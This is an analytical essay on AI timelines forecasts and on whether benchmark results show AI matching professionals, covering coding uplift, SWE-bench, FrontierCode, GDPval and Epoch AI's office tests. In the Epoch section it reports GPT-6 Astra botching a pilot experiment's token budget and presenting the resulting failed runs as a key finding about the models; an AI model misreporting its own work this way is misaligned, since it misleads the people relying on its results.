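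The model estimates the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need, then projects when developers will reach it. It originally based this requirement on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, explains why the group looked for a better basis. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to replacing a company's engineers, or whether any finite length does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the assumption used can shift the projected date enormously.

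The group's preferred substitute is coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus one. In the simplest version, this doubles at a constant rate until AI is good enough:

months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

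| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2× | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 4× (average in a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04× (low end of a METR study of programmers) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The formula subtracts one from today's uplift, so an error in that figure can greatly change the result. Changing the uplift from 1.04 to 2 changes the remaining distance 25-fold. The doubling time is less sensitive to exaggeration, since staff who always overstate their uplift by the same proportion would still report much the same growth. But if they exaggerated more as the models improved, the trend would be too steep as well.

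This simple version does not include compute. The full model does, and uplift is one way to set its requirement for effective compute, while revenue is another. Kokotajlo got similar dates from the three methods. Weighing them together, he gave a median of November 2027 for an Automated Coder. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

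### The November forecasts

METR's assessment sharply changed the views of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they take it to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

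They now focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. All of the authors expect it in 2027, provided that developers don't deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several calculations point to similar dates for the researcher:

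| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7× | February 2027 |

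Most of the methods draw on Anthropic's staff or on METR's reading of Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those sources have overstated AI's effect, several of the dates are too early.

The February date is also weak because the group got it by running its existing model and discarding every simulated future that didn't reach 1.7× by November. The model gave that figure a very low probability, so only simulations with unusual settings reached it, and those settings make the next steps fast too. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2× in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Lifland and colleagues mostly treat the poor fit as a sign that the model was wrong, although they reached no firm conclusion about why. It could also mean that 1.7× is too high. With Tadepalli's split, AI's own contribution would be 2^0.44, or about 1.4×. With METR's low figure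 of 1.3× for the overall speed-up and the same 80% share, it would be about 1.2×.

There is some reason to trust the higher figure. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before he wrote, whereas Greenblatt had expected only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. Anthropic was closest to the evidence and was less surprised than the outside forecasters, so it is reasonable to move a forecast earlier, perhaps by a year or more for the work of AI researchers.

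That isn't enough to support the forecast for all white-collar work, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Anthropic's researchers have unusual advantages in using AI. They know the models very well, can run thousands of experiments on their own computers, and often get a numerical result within hours. Accountants and management consultants have few of those advantages, so even if the pace at Anthropic doubled, the date when AI can do their jobs could change much less.

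## Whether passing tasks means matching professionals

METR judged Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, and most tests of AI use such tasks because evaluators can score them quickly. Employers have plenty of well-specified tasks too, but they also pay professionals to work out what a client wants and to notice when an instruction can't be right. Few tests cover either skill. The difference is easiest to study in programming, where programmers have reviewed work that passed the tests.

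### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programmers from August 2024, when OpenAI published it, until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using it. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes the tests for the original human fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training and could recall details of the human fixes. Many of the tests were also unfair because they required one way of writing the fix or checked for features that the bug report never mentioned.

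OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found serious faults in at least 59% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that programmed perfectly but had never seen the answers would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best models already scored about 81%. At that level, a model could easily score higher by remembering the answers better instead of programming better.

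Tests can accept bad work as well as unfairly reject good work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. Some of the AI's changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others were just badly written.

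The result shows that the test score was a poor guide to how much of the AI's work a project could use as it stood. But that doesn't mean half of the work was beyond repair. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a test designed to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task turning problems from their own projects into tests. They also listed what they would require of a change before merging it. A solution that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the original version accepted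 bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, the test OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

FrontierCode differs from other tests mainly in how much its prompts leave out. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task is to write a faster version of part of a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features to omit, the library version that the checking program will compare against, and the required speedup of at least 5,000 times. A FrontierCode prompt, by contrast, might describe a bug in one part of the code without mentioning that a similar part has the same bug. A thorough engineer would find and fix both, so the developers penalize a model that fixes only one.

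| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The new version has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and it separates the models far more clearly. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison Anthropic published in November.

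The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero and none can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of attempts must have passed every blocker. If those attempts averaged 80%, the share that passed would be 61%. The tasks are also harder than most of a programmer's weekly work. Still, if four in ten of a programmer's changes had a serious fault, a colleague would need to check every change.

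### Tasks from inside AI companies

Some practitioners think the leading models are already good enough. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used over 20 billion tokens on every practical task its writers could think of. They concluded that the model belonged to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

OpenAI's experience with agents in its own research is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up that research and where they still do badly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

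The sceptic Ramez Naam thinks these figures undermine forecasts based on METR's time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimated the horizons that OpenAI's and Google's models should have, given their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared them with what the companies saw in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also estimated that the best model on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

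One objection that Naam considers is that real assignments include some that are impossible. This could matter a great deal at 80% success. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that nobody could complete 19% of assignments as written. To succeed at 80% of all assignments, an AI would need to complete almost 99% of the others. If success falls with length as it does on METR's tasks, where the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, that requirement alone would make the measured 80% horizon about 32 times shorter. Nearly the whole gap for OpenAI could then come from bad assignments. (A good employee would at least go back and ask what the boss meant.)

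At 50% success, the same assumption would shorten the horizon by a factor of only 1.7. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, whereas public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The gap is still more than tenfold, though the models and tasks are not quite comparable. Naam is therefore right that task lengths from tests don't carry over directly to everyday work, but his choice of an 80% success rate may exaggerate the gap.

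AI models can outperform specialists when the goal is clear and measurable. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a test from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and gave an agent five hours without internet access to write something better. Opus 5.5 beat the original researchers on 28 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. Most programmers could not do that, yet OpenAI's agents failed most of the company's complex inference coding tasks.

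### Developers with and without AI

A company that doesn't trust AI to work alone can still give it to its programmers. METR tested how this affects their speed in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of about five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

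The trial is weak evidence about how much AI helps programmers today, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little. But the gap between what they believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate how much AI helps them.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw estimates. It also calls this type of trial unreliable, because some developers declined to take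 part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how much this can hide. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, five would take 54 minutes each and the other five would take 20 minutes each. If the developer enters all ten, METR would find that AI saves 38% of the time. If the developer refuses to do the second five without AI and leaves them out, METR would find a saving of 10%.

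Many developers also now run several agents at once. A developer who works on three two-hour tasks in parallel can finish them all in two hours, which triples their output without shortening any task. A trial that times individual tasks would not measure this gain. METR has been exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' session records.

Even a precise measure of uplift would be a poor guide to whether AI could replace the developer, as Merali's experiment showed for other professions.

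### Reports, designs and freelance projects

For other professions, the best-known comparison is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, in 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. A nurse's task might be to write a care plan, and an engineer's to design a part. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and decide whether one is better or they are equally good.

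In the first results, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, and the leading models have become considerably more capable since. By this measure, AI passed the professionals some time ago, at least on work with a complete brief and all the necessary files.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 areas, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The original freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At publication, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

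Within two months of each other, GDPval found AI close to professional level and a test of freelance projects found that it succeeded on only 2.5% of them. Part of the difference is that the freelance projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, which took professionals about seven hours. Many freelance projects also needed video, audio or three-dimensional models, which agents at the time handled badly. About 46% of the failures were work below a professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or malformed. The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and shouldn't be taken as the level of current models, but the contrast with GDPval shows the risk of judging a whole occupation by one kind of task.

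More recently, Epoch AI gave six leading models work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

Some of the mistakes were basic. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to work from, but it produced a chart that was too cluttered to read. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined.

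In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, although the two named in the title lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Epoch AI is one small organisation, and a new employee might also fail to match its house style in the first week. The test also leaves out some progress by design. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that job and removed it from the test. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the remaining tasks will always look hard. A better measure of progress would be the share of staff hours that Epoch AI has handed over to AI.

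### Choosing what is worth doing

Much of senior professionals' work is deciding which problem to work on and whether to trust a result, and these decisions can rarely be checked against an answer key. METR's November tests included this kind of judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

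According to the same account, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This rating is hard to reconcile with designs that nobody found useful, unless the bar was fairly low. A proposal can be competent without being worth a researcher's time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

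Earlier evaluations found similar weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to establish an upper limit on its ability. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. In September, METR (2026) included a set of conceptual arguments, already rated for quality, among its five tests of Opus 5.5. Such ratings are a matter of judgement, so a model that disagrees with them isn't always wrong.

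*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reached a much more favourable result. It gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, which separated the choice of experiments from the skill of carrying them out. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. This is a demanding comparison, because the best attempt could come from a different expert on each task.

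Efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and had risen roughly eightfold by September, when Opus 5.5 appeared. On that trend, the best model in December was less than a third as efficient as the best experts.

The results from TasteVal and METR are compatible because the two tests require different kinds of judgement. In TasteVal, somebody has already chosen the problem, and each experiment gives feedback on the last choice. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and may not find out for months whether anyone will use it. TasteVal's standard coding agent may also protect a model from practical errors that spoil a good idea, such as GPT-6 Astra's token budget. For an investment analyst, choosing which company to study next is like a TasteVal task, while deciding whether the firm should be in that market at all is closer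 to METR's.

### Which standards current models meet

Current models match professionals in the narrowest sense, which is finishing checkable tasks of a given length. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models can now finish software tasks longer than a full working day if the instructions are complete and a 50% success rate is good enough.

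Whether AI models meet the second standard, under which expert graders judge their work equal to that of professionals, depends on how much context the task provides. They met it by early 2026 on GDPval's tasks, which are self-contained. They don't meet it on Epoch AI's tasks, which require a model to gather context and infer a house style. FrontierCode suggests that they also often miss it on difficult programming work.

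The third standard is that a company prefers AI to its human programmers. No leading developer appears to do so yet, even though these companies have the best models and pay the least for them. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, more than almost any programmer earns. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, so it is paying for both because the agents make a good researcher more productive, not because researchers are cheaper than AI. Companies do prefer AI for particular jobs, as Epoch AI does for basic charts.

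Current models clearly don't meet the broadest standard, which is to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. One failure is enough to miss it, and Epoch AI's tests found several in the work of a single research group. No existing test could confirm that a model met this standard, because GDPval covers only 44 occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* for choosing its occupations by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven areas where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and they deliberately leave out government and real estate. That choice is sensible for tracking where AI companies will earn money but wrong for testing the broadest standard, because untested occupations may be the last ones AI masters.

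### What is closing the gaps

Most of these gaps have narrowed in the past year, and training compute has presumably kept growing, which fits the predictor reading of "compute alone". But three of the gaps have changed so differently that one curve for compute can't predict them all. Efficiency at choosing experiments rose about eightfold in nine months, while METR's rating of evaluation design moved only from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, so this gap has been widening.

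Comparisons between models also suggest that something other than total compute matters. Gemini 4 Argon, whose strong results Google credited partly to extra compute, trailed GPT-6 Astra by only six points on FrontierCode 1.1 but by more than 16 on version 2.0, which depends more on requirements that the prompt doesn't state. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall on GDPx, yet Kan and colleagues consider it bad at software engineering. The most likely explanation is that the companies trained their models on different tasks, but outsiders can't test this because the companies don't publish the tasks or how much compute they used.

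None of this evidence directly tests the strict reading, in which methods and data stay fixed. To do that, a developer would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and test them all on something like FrontierCode or Epoch AI's office tasks. If the larger models mainly wrote better code but missed the same unstated requirements, extra compute would not be closing the gap with professionals.

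Employers can close some of the gap themselves. A team can write down its project's conventions, and a firm can give an agent access to the emails in which a client explained what they wanted. This takes staff time but doesn't require a larger model. It also makes the work more like a test, because the brief is complete before the AI begins. Firms that keep good records may therefore be able to use AI for a job years before their competitors.

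TasteVal matters most for the root-cause reading, which holds that compute leads to better methods by making more experiments possible. A researcher who needs less than half the experimental compute to get the same result can get more than twice as many such results from the same chips. If that advantage carries over from the eight test problems to a developer's real research, forecasters would have to consider who or what chooses the experiments, as well as the amount of research compute, to estimate the pace of new methods.
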